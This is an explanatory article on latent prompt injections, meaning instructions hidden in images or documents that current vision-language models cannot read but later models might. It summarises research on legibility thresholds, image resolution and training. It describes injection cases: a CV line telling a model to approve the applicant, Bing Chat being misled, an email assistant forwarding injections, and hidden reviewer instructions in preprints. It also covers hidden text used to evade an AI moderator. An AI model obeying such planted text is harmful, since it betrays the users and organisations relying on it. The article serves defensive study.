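# Latent prompt injections: hidden instructions that could take effect as AI perception improves

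## What is a latent prompt injection?

A latent prompt injection is text containing instructions that could hijack an AI system but have no effect yet because current models cannot read them. The text may be in a web page, a photograph, a scanned document or a dataset. It remains there as developers release new models, one of which may be able to read it. That model might still not follow the instructions, or might be unable to do any damage by following them.

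The broader term, prompt injection, dates from 2022. A prompt is the input that a language model receives. A prompt injection is text that a developer meant the model to treat as data but that the model follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant adds a line to their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows the line as an instruction instead of assessing it as part of the CV.

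### From pixels to an answer

Many of the systems at issue are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Software first cuts the image into small squares called patches; *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) uses 16 by 16 pixels as its example. A component called the vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list based on the others so that it also includes information about the patch's surroundings. A smaller component, the projector, converts the lists into the format the language model uses for words.

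The results are visual tokens. A token is the unit a language model works in, and for text it is usually a word or part of a word. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a design in which the visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question form a single sequence. The language model computes the next token from that sequence, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete.

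Much of an image's detail can be lost when a model converts it into tokens. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, uses images of 896 by 896 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model averages the resulting 4,096 patches down to 256 tokens, so each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. If a printed page of 500 words filled the image, each token would have to represent about two words. A token is a long list of numbers and can hold more than one word, but this process doesn't transcribe individual letters. Where the strokes of a letter have run together, the language model can only guess the letter from context.

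Every such model has a legibility threshold, the point at which text becomes too small, too blurred or too low in contrast for the model to read reliably. The threshold depends on the model and on the software that prepares its images, so a change to either can move the threshold even if the text stays the same.

### The missing boundary

Mixing commands with data is an old problem in engineering. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a whistle down the line could act as a command. A new standard adopted in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which the database treats text typed into a form as a command. Programmers can prevent this by specifying in advance which part of a query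 is data.

Language models have no equivalent barrier between data and instructions. As David C explains, a model does not inherently distinguish the two and only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can make injection harder by training a model to prioritize some instructions or by marking outside material as data. But the model still does not enforce the distinction, which is why David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability. Images have the same problem because words in a photograph enter the same sequence as the user's question, and no visual token carries an enforceable record of who wrote them.

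### Indirect injection, and the latent kind

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this kind of attack, the attacker places the injected text in outside material, such as a web page or an email, that a model later takes in. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The researchers built mock applications on OpenAI's models and fed them prepared search results, pages and messages. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, on locally stored pages so that the public wouldn't encounter the injections.

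The planted instructions worked in both settings. Bing Chat gave false summaries of its search results and tried to get a user to reveal their real name. A mock email assistant forwarded the injection to other people in the address book. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but did not measure how often they succeed. They noted that the first version of a prompt they wrote often worked, even with spelling mistakes.

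A latent prompt injection is an instruction that is already in place but that current models cannot perceive, though a later model might. Whether an injection is latent depends on the model, so the same line of faint print can be latent for one model and readable by another on the same day. Someone may have written the instruction for a future model on purpose, or it may have accidentally come out too small or too blurred for the models of the time.

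### Four conditions for harm

A planted text does damage only if four conditions are met. The system must take in the item that contains it, for instance by opening the page or receiving the file. The model must read the text, and it must then follow the instructions. Finally, the system must have the authority to do damage, which depends on what its owner has connected it to. This last condition matters most for agents, which are models that can act through tools, for example by browsing, sending email or running code. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. A planted text can also do damage without tools if it changes the model's scores and the recruiter acts on them without checking.

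For one planted item and one system, the chance of harm is then a product:

P(harm) = P(taken in) × P(read, if taken in) × P(obeyed, if read) × P(damage, if obeyed)

The formula requires only that harm depends on all four steps. The steps don't have to be independent, because each factor is conditional on all the steps before it.

The numbers in the following table are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

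| Invented case | Taken in | Read | Obeyed | Damage | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Better reader, nothing else changed | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Better reader that seldom obeys | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0033 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

When the reading term alone rises from 0.01 to 0.6, the chance of harm rises sixtyfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 60 in 10,000, even though nobody has planted anything new or given the system new powers. To cancel this rise, obedience would have to fall by the same factor, from 0.2 to about 0.0033, as the last row shows. If it fell only to 0.02, the chance of harm would still be six times as high as with the older model.

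Reading an injected instruction and obeying it need separate measurements. In the preliminary experiment of *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), every model could recognise the words in a picture, but only the larger ones followed them. An attack success rate, the share of trials in which a model follows the injected text, combines the two steps. A rate near zero on blurred text might mean that the model resists such instructions or that it could not read them. The rate is likely to stay low after an upgrade only if the model resists them.

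The risks are also correlated. If 10,000 organisations run the same model, the probability that their model reads a hidden instruction can rise from 0.01 to 0.6 for all of them in the week they adopt its successor. With the invented figures, the expected number of harmed organisations then rises from 1 to 60.

### What can raise the reading term

Higher input resolution is the most direct cause. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) notes that LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels. Gemma 3 uses about seven times as many pixels. Resolution has also increased in commercial models. Anthropic raised the limit on an image's longer side to 2,576 pixels with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and said the model could take in more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models.

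Preprocessing, which is whatever software does to an image before the encoder receives it, matters as much as the nominal limit. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, warns that shrinking an oversized image can make its text less legible. OpenAI also publishes resizing rules for its models, and the two companies' default rules give very different results for an image of 3840 by 2160 pixels, the size of a 4K screen.

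| Model | Image after resizing (pixels) | Share of original width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1365 × 768 | 36% |
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1456 × 819 | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2048 × 1152 | 53% |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 3840 × 2160 | 100% |

When a picture is scaled down, the letters in it shrink in the same proportion. If a developer changes only the model name in a program, the new model may receive a much sharper version of the same file. Anthropic's newer models use the higher resolution automatically. OpenAI kept the name of its default setting, "auto", but changed what it does between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

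An ordinary document can also be shrunk for older models but not for newer ones. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, another developer guide, gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1075 by 1520 pixels. Both sides are within the older models' length limit, but the page needs 2,145 visual tokens and those models allow only 1,568, so the software shrinks it. The newer models allow 4,784 tokens and would take the scan at full size. Sharper images use more tokens, however, and an organisation that shrinks its images to save money lowers the reading term again.

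Training can lower the threshold without any change in resolution. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a vision-language model built to read illegible text. The model gets further training of its encoder, projector and language model, then reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. A developer may train a model this way so that it can read poor scans, but it would then also be able to read an injection in a poor scan.

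Looking at an image more than once has a similar effect. Some systems, including InternVL3.5, another open model, can split a large image into parts and encode each separately. Anthropic's tools for operating a computer can give the model zoomed images as well as screenshots, so a word that is too small to read in a view of the whole screen may be large enough in the close-up. A reading test that shows a model each image only once would underestimate what such an agent can read.

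The last change is in how a page reaches the model. An agent may work from a web page's text and code or from a screenshot of it. An agent that takes only the text can't see words inside a picture, however large they are, but switching to screenshots brings those words into view. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opened an article about malicious injections by asking AI agents not to run text recognition on its images. This precaution makes sense only if some agents would otherwise pick up the examples.

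Moving from page text to screenshots also hides some planted instructions from an AI system. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that about 70% of the instructions to AI systems in their web survey were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, so a screenshot would miss them. The move therefore reduces exposure to some planted texts while adding exposure to others that a search of page text would not have counted.

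### Three classes of text

People can currently read some planted text that models cannot. OpenAI warns developers that its models may struggle with small print, rotated text and non-Latin alphabets such as Japanese or Korean, all of which a suitable human reader may manage. An instruction written this way is latent, but a person who looks carefully can still find it.

Most of the publicity has gone to another class of text, which models can read but people cannot. Smithsonian Magazine reported that Nikkei Asia had found instructions to AI reviewers in white or tiny type in 17 preprints, papers posted before peer review. One instruction asked for positive reviews only. Search Engine Journal described a July 2026 court motion in which a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut had included tiny white text telling any AI model to produce output that agreed with the filing. These injections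 are not latent, because models that work from a document's underlying text already receive the hidden characters like any others.

The remaining class is text that neither people nor models can read yet. It includes text in images too degraded for either to read, and some encoded text, which looks like a jumble to a person and which a model may not decode unless asked. This class is the hardest for defenders because neither a human reviewer nor a scan with current models will find it.

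An item can change class without being edited. A model that receives a document's characters can read white text, but one that receives an image of the page may not see it. Testing a claim that a text is "unreadable" therefore requires specifying the model and how it receives the text.

### Earlier forms of the idea

The clearest precedent comes from image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category. The words on a label made no difference to classifiers that could not read. In 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a vision system that learned from pictures paired with text. According to the contributor notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read, found that it used written words to classify images, and then proposed using written words to attack it.

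The attack needed only pen and paper. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP identified the apple as an iPod, Gizmodo reported at the time. They then automated the test. CLIP's top answer for a photograph of a Chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. When the word "pizza" was printed eight times across the same photograph, the top answer changed to "pizza", at 83.7%, and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%. Across 1,000 test images, four such attacks had success rates from 36.4% to 95.4%.

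Goh and colleagues traced the effect to multimodal neurons, which respond to both a picture of a thing and its written name, and argued that the attacks work only on models with such neurons. OpenAI believed that earlier systems did not have this weakness. Later work supports the view that the weakness comes from the model's ability to read text in images. *Less is More* (2023) reports that CLIP became more robust when text regions were removed from its training images. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes the problem as persisting across model sizes and cites a test of 99 models in which written labels cut accuracy by 26% on average.

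CLIP is good evidence that a new ability to read can turn harmless writing into an attack, but weaker evidence for the rest of the chain. CLIP mislabelled pictures and followed no instructions, so the episode is hardly any evidence about whether a model would obey the text it reads. The researchers also made their labels specifically for the attack, after they knew the model could read, rather than planting them years earlier.

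Writing from 2023 contains parts of the idea that an injection could have no effect until models improve. In February of that year, Greshake and colleagues observed that more capable models and new kinds of input could make new injections possible, and that similar attacks should follow with any further kind of input. They came closest to describing a latent injection when they discussed encoded text. In their experiment, they had to tell the model to decode the planted prompt, but they suggested that a future model might decode it without being told. This matches the pattern of a latent injection, except that the obstacle is decoding the text rather than seeing it.

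In May 2023, *The near-infinite attack vectors of AI* (Breunig, 2023) described data poisoning, a different route to a delayed effect. An attacker places material in a training dataset so that models trained on it behave as the attacker wants. Breunig compared the method to post-hypnotic suggestion and called the planted items "latent threats", nearly impossible to find in such large datasets. The effect is delayed because the text acts only through a model that is later trained on it. A latent prompt injection can remain inactive for just as long and then affect a model with no previous exposure to it.

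Breunig also saw that whoever plants such text can't check whether it works until new models ship. Defenders can't test a model that doesn't exist either. People have addressed text to unbuilt models anyway. *An open letter to future AI* (2025), a blog post that its writer also put on GitHub, opens by explaining that its wording is meant to catch the attention of AI training runs. The letter is legible, not hidden, and there is no sign that it has affected any model.

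## Do newer models read smaller and blurrier text?

Text planted for a future model can take effect only if that model can read text that current models cannot. Newer models can read smaller text when it is clean. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, needs letters about 7 pixels high to read them reliably, while most 2026 models need about 5. There is less evidence on blurred text in real scenes, where the clearest gain came from giving a small model extra training.

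### Filming text while walking away

Both findings come from *Hawkeye*, the October 2026 study of a model built to read illegible text. Testing this kind of reading is difficult because someone has to know what the illegible text says. To solve this, researchers at the University of Michigan paid people to film objects such as food packets and books, starting close up, with the text clearly readable, and walking backwards for about eight seconds. The words on the object don't change, so a transcript of the first frame is also correct for the last.

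The study had 244 participants and collected 1,699 videos. GPT-5 transcribed the clear first frames, and people then checked the transcripts for the videos held back for testing and for choosing the training method, correcting about 20% of those transcripts. Software followed each object through its video and took up to six frames. The median height of the text fell from 28 pixels in the first frame to 10.9 in the last. The software estimated the later heights by measuring the letters in the first frame and scaling the result by how much the object had shrunk. Nobody checked these estimates against measurements from the later frames.

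The test set contained 1,331 frames from 224 videos, plus 241 photographs from a pilot study. The researchers tested 24 models: 20 accessed over the internet, two sizes of Hawkeye, and the two Qwen3-VL models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, that they had trained further to make Hawkeye. Every model received the same cropped images and had a single pass at each, so it could not zoom in or crop further. The researchers tested no Gemini models, and they left out Anthropic's models because these decline to reproduce the long passages from copyrighted books in the test set.

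The main score compares the words in a model's answer with the words in the transcript, ignoring their order. If the answer has M words, the transcript has N, and O words match, the score is

F1 = 2O / (M + N)

A perfect answer scores 1. If a label has 75 words and a model writes 60, of which 54 are right, the score is 2 × 54 / (75 + 60), or 0.8. Leaving words out and making them up both lower the score.

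### About 20 pixels in a scene, about 5 on a clean page

In the video frames, scores began to fall when the text was about 20 pixels high, but models could still read a good deal of the smaller text. About half the frames in the dataset have text smaller than 20 pixels, yet the best models scored about 0.73 over the whole test set.

As a control, the researchers generated 50 pages of eye-test charts, with clean digital letters in rows of decreasing size. They recorded how small the letters could get before a model read fewer than 90% of them correctly.

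| Model | Released | Smallest letters read with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 7.2 pixels |
| o3 | April 2025 | 6.6 pixels |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.3 pixels |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 6.0 pixels |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 6.0 pixels |
| Qwen3-VL and most 2026 models | 2025–2026 | about 5 pixels |

So the same models coped with letters about four times smaller on a clean page than in a real scene. A video frame may also have motion blur, glare, an awkward angle and compression damage, all of which make text harder to read. The ratio is rough because it compares the height at which word scores start to fall with the height at which character accuracy drops below 90%.

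Nearly all the models read 7-pixel letters almost perfectly, so the differences between them show up at 4 and 5 pixels.

| Model | Released | Share of characters correct at 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2025 | 0.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 0.40 |
| Hawkeye 4B | 2026 | 0.48 |

GPT-6 Astra read more than twice as many of these characters as GPT-5, so OpenAI's models have improved. But newer or larger models don't always read better, which makes these results a poor basis for predicting how future models will do. GPT-4.1 read slightly smaller letters than GPT-5, which came out four months later. At 4 pixels, Qwen3-VL-235B did as well as GPT-6 Astra despite being older. Hawkeye 4B beat them both, although it has only 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) compared with Qwen3-VL-235B's 235 billion.

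Even the best result at 4 pixels is fairly weak, since a model that gets 48% of the characters right has only fragments of a message. A model might do better on an ordinary sentence, where it can use the words it has read to guess the others, than on an eye chart, where the letters normally spell nothing.

### What training added

Hawkeye's extra training used only 6,734 video frames. On frames with text 20 pixels high or less, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score by 14.2 points out of 100 and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 9.9. The larger Hawkeye beat the three strongest outside models on these frames by 3.7 to 6.0 points.

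Some of this advantage came from familiarity with the material. Over the whole test set, the larger Hawkeye only tied with the leaders, at 0.730 against 0.731 for Qwen3-VL-235B and 0.719 for GPT-6 Astra. On the pilot photographs, a kind of image that Hawkeye hadn't trained on, it scored 0.655, against 0.773 for GPT-6 Astra. But the skill carried over to pictures the researchers took with smart glasses, mostly of things unlike those in the training videos. On those pictures, the larger Hawkeye scored 11.5 points higher than the model it came from.

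The comparison is also confounded because software enlarges Hawkeye's images threefold before the vision encoder receives them, while the original Qwen3-VL models received unenlarged images in the main tests. Enlarging a picture adds no detail, but it spreads each letter over more patches. Qwen3-VL's patches are 16 pixels high, enough to hold four tightly packed rows of 4-pixel letters. At triple size, a patch holds little more than one row. In a separate analysis of where the models direct their attention, the researchers gave Hawkeye and the original models the same enlarged images. The larger Hawkeye still gained 7.6 points on the smart-glasses pictures, while the smaller one's gain of 5.1 points was not statistically significant. Training therefore seems to account for much of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

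Better scores could also come from better guessing. Hawkeye 4B got 70% of words right on the test videos after the extra training, up from 57%. But on frames with small text, about 27% of the words it wrote were absent from the transcript both before and after the training. For GPT-5, the proportion was about 6%, and it returned nothing on 14.5% of those frames. The researchers had told every model to output nothing if no text was legible, so a low score may partly reflect caution, and an empty answer doesn't prove that the model extracted nothing from the image.

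Collecting all the videos and photographs, including pilot tests, cost $818.34. This low cost suggests that thresholds could move quickly, since a developer who wants a model to read bad photographs doesn't need to wait for a larger one.

### Parameter count

The evidence that adding parameters alone helps models read better is weak. People often attribute better reading to "scale", but that word can also refer to image resolution, the amount of training data or the time a model spends on an answer.

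*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a study of images whose written words mislead models, compiles reading scores for five models from the LLaVA-NeXT family, released in early 2024. All five use the same vision encoder, but their language models differ in size. On OCRBench, a reading test with a maximum of 1,000 points, the version with 7 billion parameters scored 532 and the one with 13 billion scored 537. These two are built on the same line of language models, so nearly doubling the size barely changed the score. A version with 34 billion parameters scored 574, but its language model comes from a different developer, so size may not be the only reason for its lead.

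Newer training and design made a much larger difference. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites OCRBench scores of 832 for InternVL3.5-8B and 896 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Each has about a quarter as many parameters as the largest LLaVA-NeXT model. They also differ from it in encoder, resolution and training data, so we can't tell from the scores which change mattered most.

In their own experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how well models understand text shown as an image. They gave more than 30 models the same 1,500 questions, once as ordinary text and once as images of that text. The difference in accuracy shows how much a model loses by having to read pixels. Two of the model families cover a wide range of sizes.

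| Model and parameters | Correct, question as text | Correct, question as image | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, 2 billion | 53.3% | 42.4% | 10.9 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 59.3% | 50.2% | 9.1 |
| InternVL3.5, 30 billion | 65.5% | 54.7% | 10.8 |
| InternVL3.5, 241 billion | 71.9% | 58.2% | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 49.6% | 43.1% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 59.1% | 52.3% | 6.8 |
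| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 66.7% | 50.8% | 15.9 |

The larger InternVL3.5 models answered more questions correctly in both forms, but the accuracy lost by reading pixels didn't shrink with size. In both families, the largest model lost the most. Total parameter count is a rough measure here, because the 30-billion-parameter models use only about 3 billion parameters per token and the 241-billion-parameter model uses about 28 billion.

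Among models of similar size, MiMo-VL-7B-RL lost 0.3 points and NEO-9B-SFT lost 31.0, which suggests that the loss depends mainly on training and design. Among commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6 points and GPT-5.2 lost 11.7.

Only part of this loss comes from failing to make out letters. Liu and colleagues had a separate text-recognition program transcribe the images, then gave the transcripts to two of the 8-billion-parameter models. The loss fell from 6.8 points to 3.1 for Qwen3-VL and from 9.1 to 2.4 for InternVL3.5. More than half of it therefore came from extracting the text, and the rest presumably came from problems such as lost layout or transcription errors. Most of the questions were also in comfortably large type, so the experiment is weak evidence about the smallest letters a model can read. Small type did increase the loss, which for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking was 3.1 points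 overall but 7.7 with 9-point type.

*Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a related skill, recognising the font, size, style and colour of printed text. Qwen2.5-VL scored 51.2% with 7 billion parameters, 47.5% with 32 billion and 51.1% with 72 billion. Extra training on 3,000 artificial examples brought a small model close to the best commercial one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes mainly from gaps in the training data. This is only indirect evidence about legibility, since the models could already read the words.

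### Larger images

The clearest change in the companies' own documents is in resolution. In October 2025, Anthropic advised developers to keep images under about 1.15 million pixels, and its software shrank anything much larger. Claude Opus 4.7 came with a higher limit of about 3.75 million pixels.

OpenAI's limits rose even more. According to OpenAI, the software for GPT-5 shrinks a large image until its shorter side is 768 pixels, leaving at most about 1.6 million pixels. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that GPT-5.4 could take images of more than 10 million pixels without compression, although developers had to request this setting. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels by default, or about 30 million pixels, roughly twenty times GPT-5's limit.

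These rules and the eye-chart results together give a rough idea of how much each kind of progress contributes. GPT-5 receives a screenshot of 3840 by 2160 pixels at 36% of its original width, so letters must be about 18 pixels high in the original to reach the model at its threshold of 6.3 pixels. GPT-6 Astra receives the screenshot at full size. If its threshold is about 5 pixels, like that of most newer models, it can read letters 3.5 times smaller than GPT-5 can. Resolution accounts for a factor of 2.8, and the lower threshold for only about 1.26. The calculation assumes that the software didn't shrink the eye charts before GPT-5 received them.

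A higher limit on image size helps only with images that exceeded the old limit, so it would not help with text that is already small in the file. By the last frames of the Hawkeye videos, the cropped objects were typically about 300 pixels across, well within the limits of every recent model.

Tests that change the resolution but keep the same model give the cleanest evidence, but they are scarce. *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, a guide from OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, compared low and default detail on 1,730 visual questions. At low detail, models that answer without a reasoning stage became less accurate on text-heavy images. More pixels don't always help. When Zhou and colleagues varied the size of their images, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did worse when the images were either smaller or larger than the originals.

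Google also lets developers choose the level of detail. Its developer guide *Media resolution* lists about 280 tokens per image for Gemini 3 at the low setting and 1,120 by default, with an even higher setting for tasks such as operating a computer.

### Time to look

The *Hawkeye* results are a lower bound on what the models can read, because the researchers wanted answers fast enough for smart glasses. The models could not zoom, crop or read the image again, though they may have done some reasoning, since the commercial ones ran at their providers' default reasoning settings. *Hawkeye* reports that performance improves substantially when a model can reason about an image step by step, which takes 1 to 7 minutes per image. It gives no scores for this slower method, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

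Liu and colleagues also asked models to reason step by step about questions shown as images. This made little difference to Qwen3-VL-8B but helped InternVL3.5-8B considerably on two of four question sets. The questions themselves require reasoning, so the gain may not have come from better reading.

A single-pass threshold is therefore good evidence of what a model can read, but an organisation worried about planted text can't rely on it to show what the model can't read. Models can also miss text for reasons other than letter height. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) documents pictures containing words that people can read by squinting, but in which leading models report no text.

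## What text can people read that leading models still miss?

Models can also miss large letters. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* studies words that people can read by squinting, with letters made of broad areas of light and dark. The researchers, from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and elsewhere, collected 1,076 examples of this "Squint Text" from a real moderation system. People who transcribed the text scored 98.6 out of 100, while the best of four leading models scored 24.4. Training a much smaller model to read such text raised its score from 26.5 to 88.6.

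### Pictures from a moderation system

Most of the 1,076 pictures are profile photos with a web address, contact details or a slogan worked into the scene. The AI reviewer that checks posts on the platform missed this text, so the collection shows that people already use such text to get past AI systems. It can't show how common this is, because the researchers chose pictures that contained the text.

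Models also miss hateful material hidden in pictures. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) cites earlier tests of nine vision-language models on pictures with hidden slurs or extremist symbols. None was more than 10.2% accurate, even with prompts that told them about illusions.

The score in the Squint Text study measures how close an answer is to the correct text. It starts from the edit distance d, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one text into the other. The similarity is then

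similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text)

Suppose the correct text is "OPEN UNTIL NINE", which has 15 characters including spaces, and a model writes "OPEN UNTIL FIVE". Two letters are wrong, so the similarity is 1 − 2/15, or 0.87. In the usual version of this score, any similarity of 0.5 or less counts as zero, so an answer with eight wrong letters would score zero. The final score is the average over all the pictures, multiplied by 100.

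Qwen3-VL-235B did best of the four leading models, with 24.4. For the other three, the researchers also sorted the answers that scored zero.

| Model | Score | Pictures scored zero | Wrong text | Empty answer | Said it could not read or view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 744 | 307 | 437 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 816 | 371 | 445 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 947 | 365 | 19 | 561 |

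(Two of GPT-6 Astra's answers fit none of these groups.)

Claude Opus 5 scored zero on 744 pictures, so its overall score of 22.3 implies an average of about 72 on the other 332. The other two models' results were similarly all-or-nothing. Some of the models' points may come from ordinary text in the pictures rather than hidden text, because the correct transcripts include both.

GPT-6 Astra's last place is weak evidence that it perceives less than the others. In more than half of its failures, it replied that it could not read the text or view the image. Like GPT-5's empty answers on small text, these replies may partly reflect caution. An update that made the model guess more often could raise its score without changing what it perceives.

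The mix of scripts also affects the ranking. Nearly all the pictures contain both Chinese characters and Latin letters. Claude Opus 5 and the small untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, both scored 33.5 on the Latin letters alone, but on the Chinese characters Claude Opus 5 scored 14.3 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 24.3.

### Where the text gets lost

To find out why models miss this text, the researchers examined the internal features of Qwen3.5-9B. They made 500 pairs of artificial pictures, each pair showing a similar scene with and without hidden text. Without changing the model, they then trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart using only the numbers inside its vision encoder.

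The researchers measured the classifiers by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen picture with text than to a randomly chosen picture without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers reached 0.956 to 0.981, depending on which layer of the encoder they used. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a check, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

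So the encoder detects text even when the model answers that there is none, and this mismatch might serve as an early warning. The content of the text is much harder to recover. The researchers trained further classifiers to identify individual characters from a set of ten. The best AUC was 0.718 for Chinese characters and 0.612 for Latin letters, better than chance but far from reliable.

Part of the difficulty is finding the relevant parts of the image. These classifiers averaged the features of the whole picture, most of which has nothing to do with any one character. In one layer, using only the patches on a character's strokes gave an AUC of 0.774, compared with 0.684 for the same number of patches picked at random from the area around the text. The next step in the model, which merges neighbouring patches before the language model receives them, changed the AUC by at most 0.018, so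 the characters were already hard to identify before that step.

The researchers next tested three possible causes on the real pictures: fine texture that masks the letters, too many visual tokens, and poor contrast. Smoothing away fine detail raised the score from 26.4 to 39.3 with the number of tokens unchanged. Cutting the input to 64 tokens gave only 29.2, but doing both gave 67.0. Raising the contrast alone slightly lowered the score.

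Fine texture is therefore a major cause. The number of tokens may also matter, but the experiment can't separate the two effects because reducing the tokens also removed some fine detail. The untrained model did much better, scoring 59.0, when it received a smaller copy of each picture alongside the original.

### Two texts in the same place

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, September 2026) shows the effect of fine detail more directly. The study used 300 images, each with two English texts in the same place, one in thin outlines and one in soft shading. Ten people took part, two per image, and they read both texts perfectly in 96.0% of cases.

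The six models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows the share of texts that people and models transcribed exactly.

| Text and image size | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Outlined text, full size | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| Shaded text, full size | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| Outlined text, reduced size | 0% | 0% |
| Shaded text, reduced size | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

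Telling the models that the image contained two texts, and how to separate them, hardly helped when the image was full size. Some models picked out a few shaded letters and guessed the rest, but more often they invented a second phrase unrelated to the real one. The same models read the shaded text almost perfectly once the image was small enough for the outlines to disappear, so they could recognise the shaded letters when the sharper ones weren't in the way.

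The study covered one style of lettering in one language and left out the companies' top models. In Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI*, the font's designer said that Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had also failed to read the hidden message. Some users said they had guided models to the message by explaining how the font worked. The designer wanted to keep bots from harvesting people's writing, so text that models can't read is not always created with bad intentions.

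These results suggest that higher resolution has mixed effects. It helps models read small print but also preserves the fine detail that masks coarser text. An upgrade that stops shrinking images could therefore make some planted text easier for the model to read and other text harder.

Models also miss some text for reasons other than fine texture. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested Chinese characters and English words whose parts were fragmented or overlapping. People read all of them, but no model fully identified more than about 5% of the Chinese idioms or 20% of the English words. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The models failed to put the pieces of a letter or word together, so one that learned to ignore fine texture might still miss this kind of text.

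### One training run

The Squint Text study used its diagnosis to design a training method with two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a teacher and a student. The teacher received the original picture, a smaller copy and the correct answer, while the student received only the original picture. As the student wrote its answer, training adjusted the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the correct answer alone because they also show which other characters look plausible.

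Of the 5,905 training examples, 3,489 were artificial pictures, many with no text. The rest were ordinary reading tasks and questions about images. No complete text from the artificial pictures appeared in the real test pictures.

| Training | Score on the 1,076 pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 26.5 |
| New method, language model only | 29.3 |
| New method, vision encoder only | 71.1 |
| New method, whole model | 88.6 |
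| Ordinary training on correct answers, whole model | 72.5 |

Ordinary training brought most of the gain, so a developer wouldn't need the new method to make much of this text readable. Training the vision encoder mattered far more than training the language model. The encoder's features also changed, with the AUC for identifying Chinese characters rising from 0.718 to 0.975 and for Latin letters from 0.612 to 0.779.

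To test whether the trained model was using the letters or just guessing well, the researchers took artificial pictures and replaced the visual tokens covering the hidden text, and a margin around it, with an average of the background. Accuracy fell from 90.5% to 71.5%. Replacing the same number of background tokens made almost no difference, so the model clearly used the text region. The remaining 71.5% suggests that other tokens also held information about the letters, which is plausible because the encoder mixes information between patches.

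Earlier work found the same split between the encoder and the language model. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested 15 models on 150 pictures with hidden text, and no model read the text in any picture on the first attempt. They then raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 0 to 86.7% by training only its encoder. Training only its language model left accuracy at 0.

Training can't recover strokes that are mostly missing from a picture. When the hidden letters in artificial pictures were very faint, the trained version of Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.5% and the original scored 59.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

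The method also worked unevenly across models. It raised InternVL3.5-8B from 12.1 to 73.4, but Ministral 3-3B only from 6.9 to 12.5. Ordinary training raised Ministral to 48.1. The teacher copy of Ministral often wrote something irrelevant even when it had the correct answer, which may explain the poor result.

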